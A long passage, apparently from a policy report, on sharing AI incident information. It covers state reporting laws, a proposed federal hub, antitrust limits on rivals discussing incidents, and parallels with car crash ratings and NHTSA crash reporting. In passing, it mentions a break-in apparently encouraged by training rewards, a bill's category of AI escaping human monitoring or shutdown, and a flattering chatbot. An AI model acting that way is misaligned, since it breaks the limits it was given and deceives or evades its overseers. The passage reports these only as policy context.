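The states will publish annual summaries of the reports, with California's first due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If a developer reports an incident in January 2027, other companies might first read about it a year later in California's or New York's summary, or two years later in Illinois's. The summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out trade secrets. There are so few frontier developers, and the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow, that a year's total could easily be one or zero. New York and Illinois can at least add anything their officials consider relevant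 to safety, which would let them publish a lesson without naming the company.

Large developers must also send all three states regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal near misses that never become reportable incidents. New York may share the summaries with other government bodies, but the sharing provisions in California's and Illinois's laws don't mention them. Arnold and Llerena complain that such information is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

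Illinois offers one way around the problem, an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires large developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. An earlier text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to unredacted material but let the developer restrict their notes and require them to read it on its premises. Outsiders could then examine secrets without taking them away. But the audits check whether a company follows its own safety rules, so they may do little to explain why a particular incident happened.

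### Trying to have both

Arnold and Llerena suggest reporting in two stages. A developer would send a simple notice at once and a full account after it had dealt with the incident. Officials could warn companies with the same flaw and demand more details when needed. This would produce much better reports, but a developer that expects investigators to follow up may volunteer less.

A law could also release secrets after a delay. Under the pesticide law in the Monsanto case, competitors could rely on certain new data during the first ten years only with the company's permission. For some years afterwards, they could rely on it if they paid. Ten years would be far too long for AI, but the same arrangement could work with a period of months. Choosing the period would be difficult because some secrets keep their value much longer than others.

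The most developed proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), would have Congress create a voluntary federal reporting hub. The hub would probably be at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and does not punish companies. Reporting forms would accept a lot of information but require very little. Contributors could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and only government agencies would see sensitive details of contributors' systems.

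Croxton and colleagues also propose an incentive for companies to share with one another. A company that let other contributors see a redacted, anonymous version of its report could get earlier or fuller access to theirs. Companies could refuse, but they would lose that access. This proposal also relies on reciprocity, and the hub would find it just as hard to tell which of the companies that reported nothing had something to report.

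Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, argues that a statute should guarantee the hub's confidentiality. Monsanto's case supports this, since the company could claim compensation only for data it had submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality. Congress would still need to decide what other agencies may see. Croxton and colleagues suggest that the staff might pass incidents to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with steps to limit retribution. A developer's lawyers would want those steps in writing after the FTC's subpoenas in 2026.

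In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues put the cost at $10m to $25m a year. That is small beside a frontier developer's budget but large for the government bodies concerned. The American AI Safety Institute had only $10m for all its work in the 2024 financial year, according to the paper.

The Future Society, a non-profit, wants reporting to be compulsory for the most serious events, such as deaths, and voluntary for near misses. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a similar division. They warn that a broad or vague duty could discourage companies from taking part, or overwhelm officials with poor reports.

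Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a related objection in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He thinks that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might not yield much useful information, and he would limit them to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company could use its participation to show a court that it had acted reasonably. Participation would help a company that learned from others' reports and fixed its own product, but it would hurt one whose own report showed that it had known about a danger and done nothing.

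Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, gave Bloomberg Government a commercial argument for collecting incident data. Without good government statistics, he said, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. A careful developer would therefore gain from a hub that published reliable totals, even if it named no one.

A federal system could also replace some of the state reports. All three states let a developer comply by following a federal standard at least roughly as strict as their own, though New York would still require a copy of each report and Illinois would still require independent audits. A purely voluntary hub would probably not qualify. Two bills introduced in 2024 would have set up a public database of AI incidents or ordered a study of one, but neither became law.

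## When antitrust law allows rivals to discuss incidents

Under American reporting laws, incident reports go to officials, so a developer that wants a rival to learn from its failure usually has to tell the rival directly. Company lawyers worry about private talks between competitors because antitrust law punishes companies that agree to compete less, and a call about an incident can easily turn to what each company plans to release next.

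### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A violation requires an agreement, which can be unwritten. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

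Some agreements are illegal in themselves ("per se") because they nearly always harm customers. Competitors may not fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and a court will not listen to their reasons for doing so. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under a test called the rule of reason:

1. The person suing must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices or slowing the development of new products.
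2. If they succeed, the companies must show that the agreement also helped competition, for example by making products better.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

An antitrust claim against an ordinary exchange of incident information would probably fail at the first step, because describing a software flaw to a rival seems unlikely to raise prices.

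Companies can't rely on safety alone to justify an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer would therefore do better to argue that sharing incidents improves its products and makes customers more willing to buy them.

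The penalties for violating antitrust law are severe. The Department of Justice (DOJ) can bring criminal charges, which it normally reserves for agreements that are illegal in themselves. The FTC and state attorneys general can also sue, as can customers and competitors, who can claim three times their losses.

### How courts treat exchanges of information

Courts usually apply the rule of reason when competitors merely exchange information, and two timber cases show what they look for. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent one another detailed reports of their sales, stocks and prices, and met to discuss future production. The Supreme Court found this illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, it allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and past prices without showing which company they came from.

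In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanging information can make a market more competitive, and that the effect depends largely on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. Exchanges between frontier AI companies pose a greater risk to competition because there are only a few of them, and they can easily watch one another and adjust their plans. But incident reports are a much safer kind of information to share, since most of what they contain is about the past and has nothing to do with prices.

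More recent cases have mostly concerned software that recommends prices. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts have treated whether the software pools competitors' non-public information as the decisive question. An incident exchange also pools non-public information, but doesn't use it to set prices.

Antitrust lawyers worry most about competitively sensitive information, meaning facts such as prices, output, costs or release plans that could help rivals coordinate. This is different from a trade secret, such as a closely guarded reward design, which would probably help a rival compete harder. Launch dates can be competitively sensitive even when many in the industry have already guessed them, because two developers who confirm their dates to each other can both stop rushing to release.

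### What developers can safely discuss

The table sorts the contents of an incident discussion by antitrust risk.

| Subject | Risk | A safer way to share the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cause and fix | Low | Describe them fully, and let each company choose its own fix |
| Capability thresholds | Middle | Share the test and what it found, and let each company set its own limit |
| Release dates and training plans | High | Say only whether models already in use have the flaw |
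| An agreed pause | High | Let each company decide alone, or ask the government to require it |

Sharing an incident's technical cause and fix carries little antitrust risk because the information helps rivals build better products. A legal commentary on Mondaq groups incident reports with model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques, which resemble the computer-security information that companies already share. The risk would rise if the companies agreed to do no more than a set minimum to fix the flaw.

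A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back. Rivals that discuss a threshold can reveal how good their unreleased models are, and an agreement on one can determine which products reach the market. *The “Safety” Cartel* (2026), a newsletter article, points out that companies that help set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. But common standards can help customers compare products and save developers from inventing their own tests, so a court would probably weigh these benefits against any harm to competition.

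Release dates and training plans are risky to share because a rival can use them to judge how much competition to expect. If OpenAI knows that Anthropic won't launch a model before March, it has less reason to finish its own in January. Other developers rarely need a release date to fix a flaw.

An agreed pause is the most dangerous subject because it looks like a restriction on output. Felstead compares four versions of a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would stop work after a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities:

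- If each developer pauses voluntarily, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may well treat it as illegal in itself.
- If each developer separately promises an outside auditor that it will pause when anyone's model fails, the arrangement may still restrict output. The developers would have a better argument for the rule of reason, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion.
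- If a law requires the pause, developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its tests. Telling Anthropic about the package service and the impossible tasks would have carried very little antitrust risk. Agreeing with Anthropic on a date for both companies to restart would have been riskier, even if the same engineers had discussed everything on one call.

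### The guidance companies can use

In 2000, the DOJ and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered research projects that had at least three independent rivals capable of similar work. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

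The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson later claimed that his predecessors had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*. The withdrawal didn't make any collaboration illegal, since the guidelines had never bound the courts. But lawyers lost a document they could cite when approving a collaboration.

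By 2014, companies' lawyers had been warning them not to share information about computer security threats with competitors. In April of that year, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission replied in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They explained that technical details, such as the signature of malicious software, are very different from prices or business plans. Congress went further in December 2015, when it included an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The exemption covers only the security information that the rest of the Act covers, so it leaves out most lessons about training AI models.

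In February 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several free-market groups asked for guidance on AI safety or security. The agencies had not published replacement guidelines by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September, Stanley Woodward, who runs the DOJ's antitrust division, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported. No update seems to have appeared by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for one.

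Companies can also ask the DOJ about a specific plan through its business-review procedure. The DOJ can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. Even a favourable answer describes only its present intention. The process often takes months, which is too slow for a single incident, but a company could use it to get a favourable answer on the rules of a permanent exchange.

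In 2000, the DOJ told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyberattacks. In 2014, it gave the same answer to CyberPoint, whose TruSTAR platform would let members share reports of security incidents and ways to fix them. An AI incident exchange with similar limits would have a good chance of getting the same answer.

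### Joint research, and the European rule

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the DOJ and the FTC of their venture are liable only for actual damages, instead of three times that amount. The Act covers the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, which seems broad enough to include many incident reports. It does not cover agreements to restrict output, and it covers exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales only if the venture reasonably needs them.

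The protection applies to companies that make or carry out a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, by two people who worked on a proposed exemption, argues that formal contracts rarely suit fast-moving research. This objection is good when two engineers want to talk the same day, but weaker for a permanent exchange, whose members could sign one agreement in advance and use it for every incident.

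European law is somewhat stricter about conversations. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so regulators don't have to prove that competitors formally agreed. Even a single meeting can break the law if companies use it to reduce uncertainty about what each will do. However, the law exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefits, including certain research agreements. Sharing a technical account of a failure should therefore be fairly safe in Europe too, but discussing plans even once could be risky.

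### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing for slower AI development. He thought some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between competitors.

Ferguson responded three days later at Georgetown University. He said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. New rules would make it harder for smaller companies to enter the market, and an exemption would then let the established ones coordinate. Mondaq quotes him as saying, more briefly, that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging".

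Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on behalf of smaller firms, arguing that if AI is as important as its developers claim, a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with Anthropic for business customers, so Gomez was also defending his own company.

Others thought a waiver was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Woodward offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, and said on 17 September that nobody had asked for a meeting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. He cited airlines as companies that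 help one another with safety.

Lehane and Amodei disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Asianet Newsable's summary of Bloomberg's report described the three companies' talks as cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development. Amodei wanted room for both cooperation on safety and an agreement to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A company that only wants to warn a rival about a flaw needs much less than such an exemption.

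For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought that guidance or a business-review letter would help. One warned that asking regulators to weigh safety against competition might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision and would invite companies to cite other social goals as excuses. Agreements about releases are the hardest case, so the specialists would presumably worry less about companies sharing incident reports.

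### Could safety cooperation hide a cartel?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that agreeing to slow down would suit AI companies that are losing money. Each has to spend heavily on training to keep up with the others, and an agreement would let them all cut that spending without fear of being overtaken. The article compares this to the trade associations that the president of General Electric promoted in the early 1930s to keep prices high. The government then let industries organise themselves in a similar way.

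Car makers provide a closer parallel, because they have twice been accused of using technical cooperation to avoid competing. In 1969 the DOJ accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that would reduce smog, partly through an agreement to share patents. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m over technical meetings with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The three companies could clean it better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

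These cases show that engineers can restrict competition without mentioning prices. But the problem in both was an agreement about what the companies would build. A developer that describes a failure and lets its rivals decide what to do has made no such agreement. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that agree to slow down from companies that invest in safety research together but set their own timetables.

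An incident exchange could also harm competition by excluding some developers. If the largest developers warn one another about dangerous flaws but don't warn a start-up, the start-up's product will be less safe and harder to sell. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against Associated Press rules that let member newspapers keep out local competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's six members do not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups, according to Just Security, so Gomez's concern applies to sharing as well as to pauses. An exchange could reduce the risk by admitting any developer that meets published security requirements.

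Government encouragement does not remove the antitrust risk. Large AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, promising to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a president can't exempt competitors from the Sherman Act by inviting them to meet. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for their price scheme even if federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved it.

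### The Banks–Schiff provision

Congress can create an exemption. On 23 July 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with matching support from both parties in the House. It would let companies exchange information about six kinds of AI security risk:

- theft, misuse or copying of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in ways that threaten national security;
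- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

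The bill covers the potential for these things to happen, so companies could share near misses. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. Information about the rewards that encouraged it would probably qualify too, because the bill protects information "relating to" a risk and is not limited to computer security. The bill is therefore much more useful than the 2015 Act for sharing lessons about training. It would still not cover a chatbot that flatters its users.

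A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that all but an "insubstantial part" of its purpose was security. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses. The exemption for sharing information would not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of prices or costs. The bill would not protect the sender's trade secrets, so the sender would still need a confidentiality agreement.

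The bill's other half would let companies agree to delay or limit the development and release of AI if they notified the DOJ first. The DOJ could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose or if the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the FTC and let either agency act against unreasonable anticompetitive conduct even if it did not increase security risks. The July text removes the FTC's role and gives companies more protection.

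This second half is much harder to defend than the first, because many delays that reduced risk would also benefit the companies commercially, and a court would struggle to tell which motive mattered more. Congress could pass the information-sharing part on its own.

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. In September, Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that lawmakers had folded the provision into the annual defence bill. The House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own after a vote to proceed failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still arguing over what to attach to the final text (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and it was unclear whether the antitrust provision would survive.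 If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The law or the lawyers?

Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration. He argues that uncertainty still deters companies, because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that wins.

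In the package flaw example, a company with a lot to gain from its rival's accident was still $10m better off describing the flaw. Suppose its lawyers think there is a 1% chance that the conversation will lead to a $300m judgment. The expected cost is $3m, so the company should still share. If the lawyers put the chance at 4%, the expected cost rises to $12m and the company should keep quiet. Guidance that persuaded the lawyers to lower their estimate from 4% to 1% would lead the company to share, even if the law stayed the same.

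There is some evidence that antitrust law deters companies from sharing information. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, because of antitrust concerns. But countering distillation might mean companies jointly refusing to serve the same customers, which is closer to a boycott than to sharing an incident report. Much of the testimony about deterrence also comes from companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption, or from people who helped write one.

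Companies' behaviour so far supports critics of an antitrust exemption. Three of the largest developers spent weeks discussing safety without a waiver, and none had taken up Woodward's offer by 17 September. Felstead suggests that developers avoid the business-review procedure because the DOJ might decline to answer and leave them more uncertain than before. That fear is reasonable for a company proposing a joint pause, but less so for one proposing an incident exchange modelled on those the DOJ has already approved.

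Antitrust law also can't explain what developers leave out of their public accounts. A company that publishes a postmortem on its own initiative has made no agreement with a competitor, so section 1 hardly affects whether it describes its rewards or failed fixes. Commercial secrecy, concern for reputation and fear of other lawsuits are much better explanations for the omissions.

Antitrust law therefore does not forbid developers from sharing the causes and fixes of AI incidents, though uncertainty about it probably discourages some private conversations, particularly at start-ups with few lawyers. A short statement from the DOJ and the FTC, modelled on their 2014 statement, would remove most of this uncertainty. It could not stop private lawsuits, but judges might find it persuasive. It would also test the companies' claim that antitrust risk keeps them from sharing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode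 AI, an advocacy group that supports the Banks–Schiff bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent", according to Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026).

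## How car makers came to compete openly on safety ratings

Airlines avoid advertising their safety, but car makers advertise their crash-test results. American law also requires the price label on a new car to show its government star ratings. Antitrust lawyers do not object, because the companies are competing. Buyers can compare two cars without learning how either company designed them, so ratings look like a way to reward safety while letting companies keep their commercial secrets.

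### From a dummy's readings to stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, began by crashing 1979 models into a barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal standard. The higher speed gave each car about 36% more energy to absorb, so the test could show differences between cars that all met the standard. At first NHTSA published the raw readings from the crash-test dummies. After Congress asked for clearer information, it introduced five-star ratings with 1994 models.

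The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995 with a crash test in which only part of the car's front hits a barrier. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, published its first results in 1997. Testers can buy a car from a dealer and crash it, so they don't need the maker's cooperation.

In one test, NHTSA crashed a 2008 Ford Focus at 35 mph with a belted dummy in each front seat. The driver's head injury criterion (HIC), a score that reflects how violently the head slowed down and for how long, was 521 against a limit of 1,000. The driver's chest reached 40 g, or forty times the acceleration of gravity, against a limit of 60 g. The formulas used for stars at the time turned these readings into chances of severe injury:

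head risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

chest risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × g))

combined risk = 1 − (1 − head risk) × (1 − chest risk)

| | Head reading | Head risk | Chest reading | Chest risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 521 | 3.9% | 40 g | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Passenger | 389 | 2.5% | 40 g | 5.9% | 8.2% |

A combined risk of 10% or less earned five stars, and 11–20% earned four, so on these readings the driver's seat only just reaches five.

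The force on the driver's right thigh came closest to its limit, at 73% of the maximum, but it did not count towards the stars. A maker that cared only about its rating had no reason to reduce that force. By 2008 most new cars were earning four or five stars, and NHTSA decided to keep the 35 mph crash but update the dummies and the injury criteria. Since the 2011 models, neck and thigh injuries have counted too. Stars now depend on what NHTSA calls relative risk, the combined chance of injury divided by a baseline of 15%. A car needs a relative risk below about two-thirds to earn five stars.

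The other two bodies combine their measurements differently. IIHS's *Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2009) sets cut-offs for each part of the body. A head score of up to 560 can earn "Good", up to 700 "Acceptable" and up to 840 "Marginal", and anything higher is "Poor". IIHS calculates this score over a shorter period, so the Ford's 521 isn't comparable. IIHS also measures how far the car's structure pushes into the cabin.

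*Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme, which awards up to 100 points in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car's weakest stage determines its star rating, so a maker cannot offset poor brakes with excellent airbags.

### Did the ratings make cars safer?

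Crash test results predict who survives on the road. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, studied head-on collisions between two cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. After he adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, the driver of the car with a good score was about 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor one. Both drivers were in the same collision, so differences in roads or weather cannot explain the result.

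In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall used a similar method on Swedish collisions. Cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars had about a 30% lower risk of severe or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating, but the risk of minor injury did not clearly differ. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated Good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated Poor.

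It is harder to show that publishing the ratings saved lives. Cars were improving for other reasons during the same years, including a federal requirement for airbags, and more people were wearing seat belts. The best evidence that ratings affect design is how quickly makers respond to a new test. When Euro NCAP started, car makers complained that its standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 earned four within months.

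The evidence on sales is weaker. The Rover 100 received one star in early 1997, its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. But it was a 1980 design near the end of its production life, and few cars have had such a bad result with so much publicity. If most cars have four or five stars, the rating gives buyers little reason to prefer one to another. Makers may care more about avoiding an embarrassing result than about winning customers with a good one.

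### Designing for the test

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This is like clipping a tree or a pole, and the force largely misses the structures that makers had built to absorb a frontal crash. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated Good, one Acceptable, and eight Marginal or Poor, although such cars generally did well in the older tests.

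Makers strengthened their cars, and in 2016 IIHS tested whether they had strengthened both sides. It took seven small SUVs rated Good on the driver's side and ran the same crash on the passenger's side. Only one would have been rated Good. In a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. Some makers had evidently strengthened mainly the side that IIHS tested. IIHS started rating the passenger's side the next year, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars were rated Good.

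Improving protection mainly on the driver's side still helped, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. IIHS later found that drivers of cars rated Good in the small-overlap test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated Poor. But a rating body has to keep looking for what its tests miss, and it takes years to get enough crash data to show whether a new test was worthwhile.

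### What crash tests cannot find

A crash test shows how well a car protects people in a collision testers choose, so it will not find a fault that nobody thought to test for. The Chevrolet Cobalt earned a Good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, but its ignition switch could slip out of position on the road and turn off the engine and airbags. Some General Motors employees knew about the switch for roughly a decade before the company recalled the car in 2014. A compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths.

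An investigation for the company blamed neglect and poor communication more than any plan to protect its reputation, so the case is weak evidence that competing on safety makes companies secretive. It is stronger evidence that a car maker can do well in public tests without disclosing a deadly fault. Regulators needed reports of real crashes, and someone had to link those reports to identify the fault.

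### The order to report automated crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required such reports for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while a person supervises.

A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Makers and operators of automated driving systems must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and must report most crashes that only damaged property by the middle of the following month. Fines can reach $27,874 a day and about $139m for a related series of violations,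 far above the $1m to $3m in the American state laws on AI incidents.

After a recent review, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026). The agency asked for approval to continue collecting reports for three years and said it planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It expected 110 companies to submit about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a report filed under the order about a September 2026 crash in Dallas.

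NHTSA refused to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work for companies. It also refused to require each fleet's total miles, and said the order was an early warning of defects and not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Without the miles, nobody can rank companies fairly from the reports, because a company with a thousand crashes might be reckless or might just have far more cars.

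### What the companies withheld

The order lets a company claim that three parts of a report are confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA announced in advance that it would publish everything else and was giving no assurance of confidentiality. It cited *Argus Leader*, the 2019 Supreme Court decision that made such assurances important. An AI reporting law could likewise settle, before any incident, which facts a developer may claim are confidential. But NHTSA was wrong to include the narrative, since most of the safety lesson would be there.

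Tesla has used these exceptions far more than anyone else. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reports that Tesla accounts for about 85% of all driver-assistance reports and withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its own reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Lambert accepts that Tesla's large share of the crashes may simply reflect how many miles its customers drive with the system on.

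Two of Tesla's reports describe fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Drawing on Electrek's investigation, Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, recounts that in each crash a 2020 Model 3 stopped in a moving freeway lane and another vehicle hit it. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged but withheld all three optional fields. The system might have stopped the car because the driver was not responding, or by mistake, or the driver might have taken over and braked. Other makers would need to know which of these happened, and they could not learn it from the Model 3's crash-test ratings, which were five stars in every NHTSA category.

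The Washington Post sued in 2024 to obtain crash records. Tesla's lawyers told the court in 2025 that rivals could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, The Drive reported. Judges have mostly agreed with Tesla. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) summarises a ruling that NHTSA had reasonably expected disclosure to harm Tesla commercially. In the Post's case, a judge found in 2026 that the version data and the narratives were confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown what harm would come from revealing whether a car was being driven in its intended conditions, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

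Version numbers might well help a rival, because they could show how fast Tesla's software was improving. The argument is much weaker for crash narratives, as Tesla's own robotaxis show. For almost a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to withhold every narrative, while Waymo, Zoox and the others published theirs. Tesla stopped withholding them in May 2026, and Electrek printed them in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

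In nine of the 17 crashes, another road user or a dog ran into the Tesla. In the other eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck. Waymo probably could not profit from learning that an SUV had slowly hit the back of a Tesla at a red light.

In two of the crashes, the car had got stuck and a remote employee took over, then drove it into a fence in one case and a construction barrier in the other. Remote staff at other services usually advise the software and let it drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A competitor thinking of letting its staff drive remotely could have learned from the first of these crashes in July 2025, but had to wait ten months.

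Secrecy probably hurt Tesla too. The order makes the existence of each crash public, so people can see when a company is withholding details, whereas an AI developer's near miss can stay unknown. In February 2026, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) compared the robotaxis' crash rate with that of human drivers. The headline might have been less harsh if the public had known how many of the crashes other drivers had caused.

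But Tesla was not open about everything. It still withheld nearly all its driver-assistance narratives in September. In November, the public version of its answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its new Cybercab contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

NHTSA reads the full reports, so it can investigate despite Tesla's secrecy. Federal law bars the agency from passing on the withheld parts, which prevents anyone else, including state transport departments, from investigating. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that the exceptions could hide critical details. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans wanted companies to report self-driving crashes to regulators.

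### When a company publishes its own safety score

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive as well as their crashes. A 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury, than human drivers would have had in the same places. Serious crashes are rare, so the second figure is less certain. Waymo employees wrote the study, but a scientific journal reviewed it and outsiders can download the data.

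In 2022 Waymo won a court order that stopped California from releasing parts of its permit application, including material on how it handles collisions. Waymo competes on results while keeping its methods secret, and crash-test ratings let car makers do roughly the same.

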